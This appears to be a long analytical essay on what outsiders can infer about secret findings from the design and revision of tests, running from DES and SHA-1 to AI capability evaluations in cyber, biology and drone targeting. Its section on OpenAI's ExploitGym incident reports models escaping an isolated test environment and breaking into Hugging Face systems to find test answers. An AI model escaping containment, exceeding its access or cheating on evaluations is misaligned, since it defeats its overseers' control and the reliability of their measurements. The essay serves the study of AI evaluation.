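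The NSA disclosed more in June 1977, when it commented line by line on Lexar's paper. It identified some of the patterns Lexar had found as design criteria, and described others as interesting structure in which it had found no weakness. Two of the confirmed criteria were that changing a single input bit always changes at least two output bits, and that changing the two middle input bits together does too. Both match rules that Coppersmith published seventeen years later. Lexar had warned, in a passage quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, that people tend to find structure in random data. The agency's comments showed that the patterns it confirmed were deliberate.

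Even so, another thirteen years passed before anyone outside published the attack. Few people were looking for it. A background paper for the workshop counted fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA. The clues also had too many possible explanations. Any designer might want small changes to spread, whether or not they knew of a particular attack. IBM had also chosen the strong tables that needed the simplest circuits from those it found, which could leave other patterns. And a trap door would explain non-random tables about as well as knowledge of a secret attack would, so the tables gave little reason to favor either explanation.

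Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found the attack differently, starting from a Japanese cipher called FEAL. Shamir presented it at the Crypto '90 conference in August 1990, and in a newsgroup post Gilmore (1990) called it the conference's biggest news. Biham and Shamir's paper, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, showed that they could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key. A refined attack later extended to the full sixteen rounds, but it needs about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

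Once Biham and Shamir had the attack, they could work out what the tables in DES were for. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), they altered the cipher in various ways and calculated how many pairs of messages a basic version of the attack would need. That version needs 2⁵⁷ pairs against the real DES, which is more work than trying every key. Changing a single entry in one table cuts the number to 2³⁷, and using random tables usually cuts it to about 2²⁰, or a million.

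A fairer comparison is with tables made of random permutations, since each DES table consists of four permutations. Biham and Shamir estimated that they could break more than 90% of ciphers with such tables using 2⁴⁷ pairs or fewer. A designer who picked permutations at random would therefore have had less than a one-in-ten chance of matching IBM's result. Tables this strong were at least ten times more likely if IBM had designed against the attack than if it had picked permutations at random. The ratio would be lower if the comparison were with a designer who had ignored the attack but followed good general rules for mixing. The tables had been in print since 1975, but readers could not do this calculation until they knew the attack.

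Shortly before the book went to press, Coppersmith told its authors that IBM had known of the attack since 1974. He would not say whether it was the strongest one the team had known. The 1994 paper is a participant's account, but other records support much of it. The NSA's 1977 comments contain two of the rules, and the cipher was published in 1975, so the tables are at least that old. Biham and Shamir built their attack on the three-table route for which IBM had a special rule.

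The NSA's contribution is less clear. Tuchman said that the agency "did not dictate a single wire". But according to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the tables and tried to persuade the company to shorten the key. An article in the SolarSPELL digital library quotes both. If the history is right, the critics were wrong to suspect the tables but right that the NSA wanted a weaker cipher in one respect, its key length.

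Mitsuru Matsui had recently developed another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which uses combinations of output bits that are close to a simple XOR of input bits. IBM's design rules for the tables prohibited this for single output bits but, as far as Coppersmith could recall, not for combinations. A reader who knew both attacks could see that the tables gave less thorough protection against Matsui's, and could guess that the designers had not known of it.

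The fifteen years between the publication of DES and the publication of the attack show only how long the attack took to appear in the open literature. A foreign intelligence service that worked out the attack from the tables would have kept it secret, and foreign governments were the readers the NSA was worried about.

### The one-line correction to the hash standard

A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short digest, and a person who signs a document electronically usually signs the digest. An attacker who finds two messages with the same digest (a collision) can pass off a signature on one as a signature on the other. The NSA designed the Secure Hash Standard of May 1993, which produced a 160-bit digest.

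On 22 April 1994, NIST announced that it would correct "a minor flaw" in the standard. NSA researchers had found the flaw while continuing to evaluate their own design. NIST said the function was less secure than previously thought, though still extremely reliable. The announcement did not describe the flaw, and neither did NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) or its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995). But the proposal printed the exact line that would change.

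The function first expands a block of sixteen 32-bit words into eighty words, making each new word by XORing four earlier ones. The correction rotates each new word one bit to the left. Cryptographers now call the original function SHA-0 and the corrected one SHA-1.

Outsiders quickly drew conclusions from NIST's announcement. One mailing-list post quoted it under the title *Secure Hash Standard (SHS/SHA) Broken by NSA* (1994), a stronger claim than any NIST had made. In *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994), Schneier argued that the NSA had adapted an academic design, Ronald Rivest's MD4, to avoid exposing one of its own, and had thereby skipped its usual years of analysis. NIST's notices confirm that SHA drew on MD4 but give no information about the NSA's review.

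Four years after the announcement, Chabaud and Joux's *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* described a weakness that the rotation repairs. Without the rotation, each bit of a new word depends only on bits in the same position in earlier words. The stretching step therefore splits into 32 identical, independent parts. Each part has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all.

The attack changes one bit as it enters the main computation, then changes further bits over the next five steps to cancel the effect. It does this many times in one message. The changes must form a pattern that the stretching step can produce, and the small size of the parts made it easy to search for suitable patterns. The best attack finds a collision in about 2⁶¹ steps. An ordinary search takes about 2⁸⁰ steps for a digest of this length, roughly 500,000 times as many. The full attack was theoretical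 in 1998, and Joux announced an actual collision in 2004.

In SHA-1, the rotation mixes the 32 parts. Chabaud and Joux found that a usable pattern would almost certainly need at least 100 of the initial changes, whereas SHA-0 has patterns with 27. Each change cuts the chance of success by a factor of at least four, so the attack is useless against SHA-1. They concluded that the NSA seemed to have designed the new stretching step to counter this kind of attack. They also mentioned a report that the agency had found a collision attack faster than an ordinary search. The NSA had therefore probably found this weakness or a closely related one, but NIST's notices do not show which.

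### Why the revision revealed more

The four years for SHA-0 and the fifteen for DES are not directly comparable. By 1998, cryptographers had known about differential cryptanalysis for eight years, and Chabaud and Joux built on it. There were also more cryptographers. Schneier wrote that a whole generation had learned the field from DES, and called its release the NSA's biggest cryptographic mistake. The DES secret was also broader, since IBM and the NSA were hiding a general method that worked on many ciphers, while the corrected line in SHA-0 concerned a flaw in a single function.

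Even so, a revision gives readers some clues that a first design doesn't. NIST planned to review the hash standard every five years, but it announced the correction within a year. That timing would have been strong evidence of a finding even if NIST had never mentioned a flaw. Readers of DES, a first design, had to choose between several explanations for its odd tables, only some of which involved a secret attack.

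The revision also gave readers two versions to compare. The weakness had to involve the stretching step, and any candidate attack had to work on the old version and fail, or at least do worse, on the new one. The attack by Chabaud and Joux follows this pattern. DES had no earlier version with weaker tables, so Biham and Shamir had to create their own variants, which was useful only because they already had the attack. NIST could have made the comparison less informative by changing several unrelated lines at once, but every extra change would have needed its own security analysis.

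### From ciphers to AI tests

A reader can compare two versions of an AI test in the same way, but a revised test is usually a weaker clue than SHA-1 was. Evaluators often have to revise tests simply because models have improved, while a standards body has no such routine reason to alter a hash function.

Outsiders took a long time to understand DES, but they will probably understand AI evaluations much sooner. A cipher's specification doesn't list the attacks it resists, so readers had to discover differential cryptanalysis before they could make sense of the DES tables. A published AI test states what it measures, so anyone who reads a permit-forging suite can tell that its designers are worried about forged permits. Readers will then know to ask whether any model has succeeded, although the evaluator can still hide the answer.

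The difficulty of an AI test is weaker evidence of secret knowledge than the strength of IBM's tables. Tables that strong would rarely have come from random choice, but an evaluator may make a test hard purely as a precaution.

The NSA's experience with Lexar is a warning for evaluators who share tests with partners. Partners will ask why certain tasks are included, and refusing to answer may make them suspicious, as it did with the critics of DES. But an evaluator who confirms some guesses and dismisses others reveals which features of the test were deliberate. A standard explanation, written before the evaluator has any findings and given to everyone, would avoid both problems for the parts of the test it covers.

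## Replacement tests in cybersecurity and biology

To avoid saturation, a designer has to match a test's difficulty to the ability of the models it will measure. Item response theory, a statistical method best known from human exams, provides formulas for doing this. A reader can use the same formulas to infer from a test's difficulty how capable its designer expected the models to be.

### From difficulty to ability

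Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the theory to as many as 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful requests or answer harmless ones, but the formulas work equally well for tests of capability. They put a model's ability and a task's difficulty on one scale. In the two-parameter version, the model's chance of success is:

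P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The parameter a is the task's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The task's information, a measure of how far one result narrows down the model's ability, is:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

A task gives the most information when its difficulty equals the model's ability. With a = 1, that maximum is 0.25. If the model's ability is three units above the task's difficulty, the model succeeds 95% of the time and the information falls to about 0.045, so it takes five or six such tasks to learn as much as from one well-matched task. A task three units too hard gives equally little information.

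Existing tests contain many questions that are poorly matched to the ability of the models being tested. One example is WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. According to *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the vast majority of its questions give little information about a model of median ability, and most of the information comes from a few questions that sharply separate stronger models from weaker ones.

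A reader could invert the formula. Suppose the parking evaluator publishes forty equally hard puzzles with a = 1, and a resident finds that the best public model solves two of them. That 5% success rate puts the model about three units below the puzzles' difficulty. If the evaluator wanted an informative test, it expected to test a model that would solve about half the puzzles, and such a model would be about three units stronger than the best public one. The resident might suspect that the evaluator has already seen such a model.

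This estimate is rough even if the resident is right about the evaluator's aim. Information falls slowly near its peak, so a designer who misses the peak by one unit still gets almost 80% of the maximum. The same puzzles would therefore suit an evaluator who expected a success rate anywhere between 27% and 73%. The resident has also estimated only the evaluator's expectation, which may have come from a forecast.

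An evaluator can make the clue even less precise by spreading the puzzles over a range of difficulty. If all forty match the model's ability, their information totals 10. If the evaluator spaces their difficulties evenly from four units below the model's ability to four units above, the total is just under 5. But if the model turns out three units stronger than expected, the spread set still gives nearly 4, while the matched set gives less than 2. A resident who sees the spread set learns the range the evaluator wanted to cover, but not where in that range the evaluator expected the model to be.

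### Harder tests for cyberattack skills

By 2026, cybersecurity evaluators had an obvious public reason to write harder tests. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-run security testing, so it benefits from this claim, but other evaluators' results support the claim.

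Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, has an older suite of short, self-contained hacking tasks. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once. The suite had saturated on simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was 98%, but it was still useful for testing how well the model avoids detection, where the average was 56%. If the tasks discriminate equally well between stronger and weaker models, the network attack tasks give less than a tenth as much information about GPT-5.6 Sol as the detection tasks.

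*FrontierCyber* describes a replacement that Irregular released in late June 2026. Models attack real phones, databases and other systems with their normal defences in place. Irregular doesn't plant weaknesses or supply an attack route, so it doesn't know the solution when it writes a challenge. Before testing any model, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely experts have examined the code, and how many steps an attack would probably need. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands, with enough in each part of the range to distinguish models of different ability.

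Irregular had begun building the benchmark about six months earlier, around the time Armadin gave up on the public tests. Since Irregular works with unreleased models, it may well have had private results that led to the same conclusion. But an evaluator without such results would also have wanted a harder test. Suppose 90% of evaluators with a secret finding would have built one at that time, and 80% of those without. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, so a reader who initially saw a 20% chance that Irregular had a secret finding would raise that estimate to 22%. In the parking example, the same kind of clue raised the reader's estimate to 43%, because hard puzzles were less common among evaluators without a secret finding.

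The difficulty labels are also a poor guide to what models can do, as the results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* show.

| Predicted band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three difficulty bands, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels didn't match how hard the challenges were for these models. Irregular acknowledges that a single prediction can be wrong, and it adjusts its estimates after seeing how models perform. Difficulty also changes as new weaknesses become public and vendors fix old ones. Irregular advises comparing models only on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in its first assessment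 and 34 of 226 later, but that doesn't mean the model had improved.

### What OpenAI's incident revealed about its test

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is a public benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The paper tested seven models, with a limit of two hours per task. The two best, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 157 and 120 tasks. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the paper, but its academic authors designed the benchmark.

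On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal cyber evaluation. They had then broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI identified the test as ExploitGym. It said it had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from pursuing risky cyber activity because it wanted to estimate their maximum ability.

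An outsider could have learned very little from these facts about the test. Any large developer might run a public benchmark that its own staff had helped to write, and Wang and colleagues had also run their main experiments with safeguards off. The serious news was what the models had done, which OpenAI announced directly. OpenAI also disclosed that one of the models was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which nobody could have worked out from ExploitGym's design.

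*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's follow-up a month later, was more informative. OpenAI explained that its models had been so persistent because, before the incident, none of them had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. This implies that its models had, between them, correctly answered the other 700, or 78% of a benchmark on which the best published score was 17%.

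The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 700 covers every OpenAI model that had attempted the tasks, over an unstated number of attempts, while Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per task. OpenAI's grader also accepted a correct answer however the model got it, while Wang and colleagues' grader required the model to use the intended flaw. Without that requirement, GPT-5.5's score in their paper rises from 120 to 210. Some of the 700 answers may have come from cheating. Even so, the 700 suggests that OpenAI's models had got much further with the benchmark than the published scores showed. The figure appeared in a remark about results that was meant to explain something else, and a reviewer who checked only the test's design would have missed it.

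By then the remark could reveal little that was still secret. On 7 August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a category in its policy for severe risks, in its upcoming Astra model. A reader who knows that would learn little more by estimating how hard OpenAI's tests are.

### Biology tests and their human baselines

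Biology tests also saturated, and they did so earlier. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the biology evaluations of eight AI developers. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public benchmarks. By June 2025, they clearly outscored the experts on most of them and had near-perfect scores on several.

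The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories, including know-how that textbooks leave out. SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. If the questions were all equally hard and a were 1, that score would put their difficulty about 1.3 units above the average expert's ability. Because the questions are hard even for specialists, a reader can explain the test's difficulty without supposing that SecureBio had seen a dangerous model.

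SecureBio has since written more tests, two of them modelled on the first. In April 2026, it ran them on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Essential methods for any molecular biology laboratory | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% |
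| World Class Biology | Rare knowledge held by a handful of experts | 53.2% |

The model outscored all the human experts on every test, except for one person who answered only two World Class Biology questions. SecureBio often gave experts only part of a test, so some individual comparisons are rough.

All four scores are fairly close to 50%, where a test gives the most information. SecureBio could not have tuned its questions to GPT-5.5 or a similar model, at least for the virology test, because Ho and Berg were already discussing that test ten months before SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. SecureBio wrote a test that was hard for people, and models later reached the level at which it measures them best. A close match between a test and a current model is therefore weak evidence that the designer had that model in mind.

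The subjects of the newer tests reveal more about experts' worries than about models. A panel of experts chose the pathogens for the Human Pathogen test and could have done so without seeing any AI results. World Class Biology suggests that ordinary experts had become too easy a comparison for models, but SecureBio's published scores show this too.

SecureBio also has tests in which a model must do work on a computer instead of answering questions. On a set of three tasks, one of which was to write code for a laboratory robot, the GPT-5.5 version beat the median expert but did not set a record. On another set of nine, which involved using specialised biological AI tools, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

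A reader who correctly infers a model's ability from a biology test still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the Washington think tank CSIS calls a skill dangerous only when it materially weakens a barrier between a particular person and a particular harm. It describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol as those with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed a multi-stage procedure. Ho and Berg likewise consider low benchmark scores reassuring but high ones highly ambiguous.

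### Other reasons for a hard test

If a test's designer leaves room for later models, the test can be hard enough to make readers suspect that the designer has seen a stronger model. For example, a designer who needs six months to build a test, and expects models to gain two units of ability in that time, would choose tasks that the best current model solves only 12% of the time. A reader who ran that model on the tasks might infer that the designer had secretly seen a much stronger one.

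The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides a real example. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations and described the results for the hardest one in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the speed of progress surprised the institute. AISI had a public reason to build a harder test, and its surprise suggests that it had not yet seen a model that could solve this one.

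Forecasts can also help a designer set a test's difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how researchers in early 2025 extended the trend on a software engineering benchmark. They predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, and it roughly did. Anyone could have made that prediction from published scores. A designer who follows such a trend may choose the same difficulty as one who has tested an unreleased model, so a reader can't infer from the difficulty alone which of them wrote the test.

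A test's difficulty is the weakest clue to what an evaluator has found when the test is meant to compare many models at once, because the designer isn't targeting a single level of ability and needs both easy and hard tasks regardless of the findings. AISI, for example, sets its narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. It used them to compare GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, with leading closed models, and found that it performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier.

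A test's difficulty is most revealing when these explanations don't fit because the tasks cluster at one level, that level is far above what public models and experts can manage, and the designer had no published reason to expect such models soon. The amount of testing can be a stronger clue than its difficulty. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote in its first year, described a system in which quick automated tests came first and worrying results triggered slower ones, up to full investigations by human experts. Anyone who knew this and learned that the experts had started could infer that an earlier test had produced a worrying or surprising result.

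### What an unsolved top band shows

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of Irregular's Elite challenges. Such a result puts an upper limit on a model's ability. Suppose a model fails all twenty tasks in a test's top band, where each task has a = 1 and the results are independent. If the model's ability matched the tasks' difficulty, the chance of twenty failures would be about one in a million. The chance would be 5% if the model were 1.8 units weaker, 87% if it were five units weaker and 99.9% if it were ten units weaker. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the model is at least 1.8 units below the top band. The failures set no lower limit, because a model that could barely use a computer would also fail all twenty tasks.

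The upper limit holds only if the tasks have solutions and the model makes a real attempt. Wang and colleagues had no reference solution for every ExploitGym task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so failing a task is not always evidence that a model lacks ability. Models may also refuse to try, as SecureBio found when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen test. More time can also matter. In a longer run, Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new ExploitGym tasks well after the two-hour limit.

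An unsolved top band does not reveal a dangerous finding, because harmless models would fail it too. If the evaluator keeps the scores secret, the band's presence doesn't reveal one either, since any designer who wants to avoid saturation will include such a band. The failures also don't show that a model is safe. GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenge, but Irregular concluded from the lower bands that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. If Irregular later added a band above Elite, however, readers would have some reason to suspect that a model had started to solve the Elite challenges.

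## Anthropic's tests of intelligence targeting and conventional weapons

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published tests of how well AI models can find people and write software for armed drones. These tests went beyond the usual domains of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The same day, Anthropic published a report on people who had misused its Claude models, and it gave that misuse as a reason for concentrating on drones. Readers can therefore compare what they would have inferred from the tests alone with Anthropic's explanation.

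### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) covers two kinds of work. One is that of a targeter, an intelligence analyst who identifies people of interest and finds out where they are. Anthropic argues that the cost of this scrutiny protects most people more than secrecy does, because data about them is often online or for sale, but an analyst's time is expensive.

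In one test, a model must link accounts on different platforms that belong to the same person and judge who matters to an investigation. The 200 tasks (68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard) use invented posts from two fictional protest movements. Claude Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anybody can download, linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones. A typical task contains about 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the posts, which an AI model wrote, are repetitive and unnatural. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how well they would do with real accounts.

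Two more tests concern location. In one, models had to work out where somebody had taken a photograph, without using search tools. In the other, they read a week of posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users, from a public dataset compiled in 2010, and estimated where each user lived.

The other kind of work is weapons engineering. A model writes flight software for a simulated small drone, sees how each flight went, and revises the software. The drone has to reach a vehicle, drop a dummy load on a target, or find its way when its satellite positioning signal is jammed or faked.

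| Model | Typical error, photographs | Typical error, text | Hits on a parked, easily visible vehicle | Hits across all nine vehicle settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20 km | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 21 km | 53% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 22 km | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26 km | 15% | 1.6% |

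The errors are medians. For comparison, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street photographs, had a median error of 151 km, though they saw different images and could look around. The text results were rarely exact enough to find a person's home. The models reliably placed only 8% of the users within a kilometre of home, and most of those users had named a street, a dormitory or a venue. In the drone tests, no model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys.

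Anthropic did not fly real drones or measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without one. It still considers the drone results a minimum estimate of what the models can do, because they had no internet access or human help.

The tasks range from ones the best models nearly always complete to ones that none can do. This range is usual in tests for comparing several models, so the main clue to what Anthropic already knew is the choice of domain.

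### The misuse that Anthropic had found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six concerned conventional weapons, a category of misuse Anthropic had identified since its previous report in November 2025.

In four of the six cases, people used Claude to design weapons or write weapons software. A group in northern Yemen worked on guidance for rockets and missiles and test-fired one rocket, apparently without success. A freelance team in Russia wrote software for a swarm of attack drones. One user in China worked on a system for intercepting torpedoes, and another on software for deciding which radars and air defences to attack. In the other two cases, a Russian buyer sought goods for defence customers, and a Chinese analyst collected public information on foreign microwave weapons.

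Anthropic gives two reasons for concentrating on drones. Current wars show how much drones matter, and the misuse report shows people using AI to work on them. Anthropic says it relies on the misuse, not the simulations, to show that the threat is real. But it doesn't say whether it would have built the drone tests without the misuse, so it's unclear how much the misuse influenced that decision.

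Anthropic does not explain the location and account-linking tests as directly. The linking tasks involve protesters, and the misuse report mentions surveillance systems for monitoring dissidents. This overlap could suggest what prompted the tests, but protesters are also an obvious choice for anyone worried about surveillance.

### What an outsider could have inferred

Suppose Anthropic had published the tests but withheld the misuse report and removed every reference to it. An outsider trying to find out whether the company had caught anyone using Claude to build armed drones would have had many public explanations for the new tests.

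The war in Ukraine had made attack drones and the jamming of satellite signals familiar. Anthropic had also publicly objected to the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, in its statement on its dispute with the US Department of War. The September tests cover largely the same subjects. In March, The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) had reported that the US military used Claude for planning and targeting support. A company in that position might well test these skills without having caught anyone misusing its models.

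The tests would have added little evidence in an illustrative calculation. Suppose 60% of developers that had caught such misuse would have built drone tests by then, compared with 40% of those that had not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An outsider could reasonably start with a high estimate, say 70%, that Anthropic had caught such misuse, because Claude has many users and Anthropic had already published three reports on misuse in 2025. The tests would raise that estimate to 78%. The outsider would have been right, but mostly because of information that was already public.

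The outsider would also have learned very little about what the misuse involved. Only one of the four weapons projects was mainly about drones, and nothing in the tests points to torpedoes, Yemen or a failed rocket launch. Drones are also a convenient subject for a test, since a language model can write flight software but can't build an aircraft, and a small drone is fairly easy to simulate. The prominence of the two Mythos models in the results might have misled an outsider, because the weapons cases involved only Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

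One of the drone tasks, the vehicle task, resembles a real case. It requires steering a drone to its target using the onboard camera, which the Russian team's software was meant to do. But Anthropic points out that Ukrainian drones already do this, so a designer could have got the idea for the task from the news.

Anthropic's new safeguards would have been a better clue. After finding the misuse, it introduced classifiers (programs that screen requests) to block work on weapons. Drone software has many civilian uses, so such a classifier will sometimes block ordinary engineers, which gives a developer reason not to add one merely as a precaution. If developers that had caught misuse were three times as likely as others to add one, the classifier alone would raise the outsider's estimate from 70% to 88%. A reviewer who edited the tests to conceal the misuse would also have to consider what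 users could learn from their blocked requests.

This comparison shows how accurate an inference would have been in one case, but not how often developers add a new domain to their evaluations after a secret finding. Anthropic explained its choice, but a developer with a more sensitive reason might not.

### Capability, misuse or concern

A developer may add a domain because it has seen a dangerous capability in a model, has seen misuse on its platform, or is worried about something it has not observed. A reader who infers that something happened could be wrong about what it was, or about whether anything happened.

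Neither misuse nor capability proves the other. Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group ever fielded a working weapon, and it warns that its counts of the weapons mentioned in the Chinese air-defence software case show the user's interests, not what the user achieved. Conversely, a model may be able to locate photographs long before anybody uses it to follow a dissident.

The two findings also matter to different readers. A rival state would want to know what a developer's best model can do. News of misuse is most useful to the people responsible, who could change their methods if they knew the developer was watching. They already knew this once Anthropic had banned their accounts, so publishing the cases revealed less than it would have during the investigation.

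OpenAI's safety framework is an example of concern without an observed danger. The first version, a beta from December 2023, listed four categories of risk to track, which were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revision published sixteen months later, stated that even OpenAI's most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It also explained that new kinds of risk may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened. Anyone who took the 2023 list as a sign that OpenAI already had a model with critical cyber capabilities would have been more than two years early, because OpenAI's announcement about Astra came in August 2026.

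A developer's next steps can help a reader tell these situations apart. Bans and new classifiers suggest misuse, while a dangerous capability is more likely to change how the developer handles the model itself. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had imposed its strictest security on work with Astra and left many research jobs paused until they met the new standard. That response also followed the Hugging Face incident, so a reader could not attribute every change to the capability finding. If a category has a definition but few tests, and the developer makes no visible change in how it operates, the category is more likely to be only a concern.

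### Why domains disappear from a list

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework shows that a missing domain is hard to interpret. It divided risks into tracked categories, which OpenAI measures for each major release, and research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track in the same way.

| Domain | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
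| Biology and chemistry | Tracked | Tracked | No change |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked | No change |
| AI self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | Tracked | A distinct risk that needs its own tests |
| Self-replication and long-range autonomy | Part of model autonomy | Research | Threat models not mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | Research | Nuclear weapons work cannot be fully studied without classified information |
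| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed | Does not meet the framework's criteria |

OpenAI now tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the dangers of persuasion needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to investigate influence operations and forbid political campaigning with its products.

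A suspicious reader could say that OpenAI might have dropped the persuasion category before a model could reach "high" risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had already reached "medium", the level below. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected OpenAI's reasoning and pointed to the old framework's "critical" level, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Such a model could plausibly cause severe harm, so OpenAI's claim that persuasion doesn't fit the framework is open to dispute. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe gave an explanation closer to the company's own, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

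The removal is weak evidence for the suspicious explanation. OpenAI changed several categories at once and dropped the "low" and "medium" levels for all of them, so it did not single out persuasion. Readers could also learn more about OpenAI's models from the "medium" ratings it had already published than from the removal. The greater loss was that OpenAI would no longer test specifically for persuasion, so outsiders would have no new ratings to compare.

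A domain can move down a list even when the danger is large. OpenAI expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and planned to prioritize them in its research, but it moved the nuclear category down the list because it could not study the subject properly in the open.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it would develop the framework further, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, still lists the three tracked categories from 2025.

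OpenAI had meanwhile brought manipulation back in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework covers the European code's four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The rules are enough to explain the domain's return, but a reader who compared only the headings could mistake it for a sign that OpenAI had found a dangerously persuasive model.

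## Disclosure rules for biology and chemistry tests

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided independently how much to explain about their tests. In biology, the large AI developers have tried to agree on common rules. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published a first version in March 2025. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts eighteen kinds of information by who should see them.

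### The three tiers

| Tier | Audience | Tier normally fixed | Tier may depend on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, high-level methods, methods and results for public benchmarks, participants' backgrounds, study limitations | Models tested, example tasks, analysis methods, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Fully specified threat models, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation methods |
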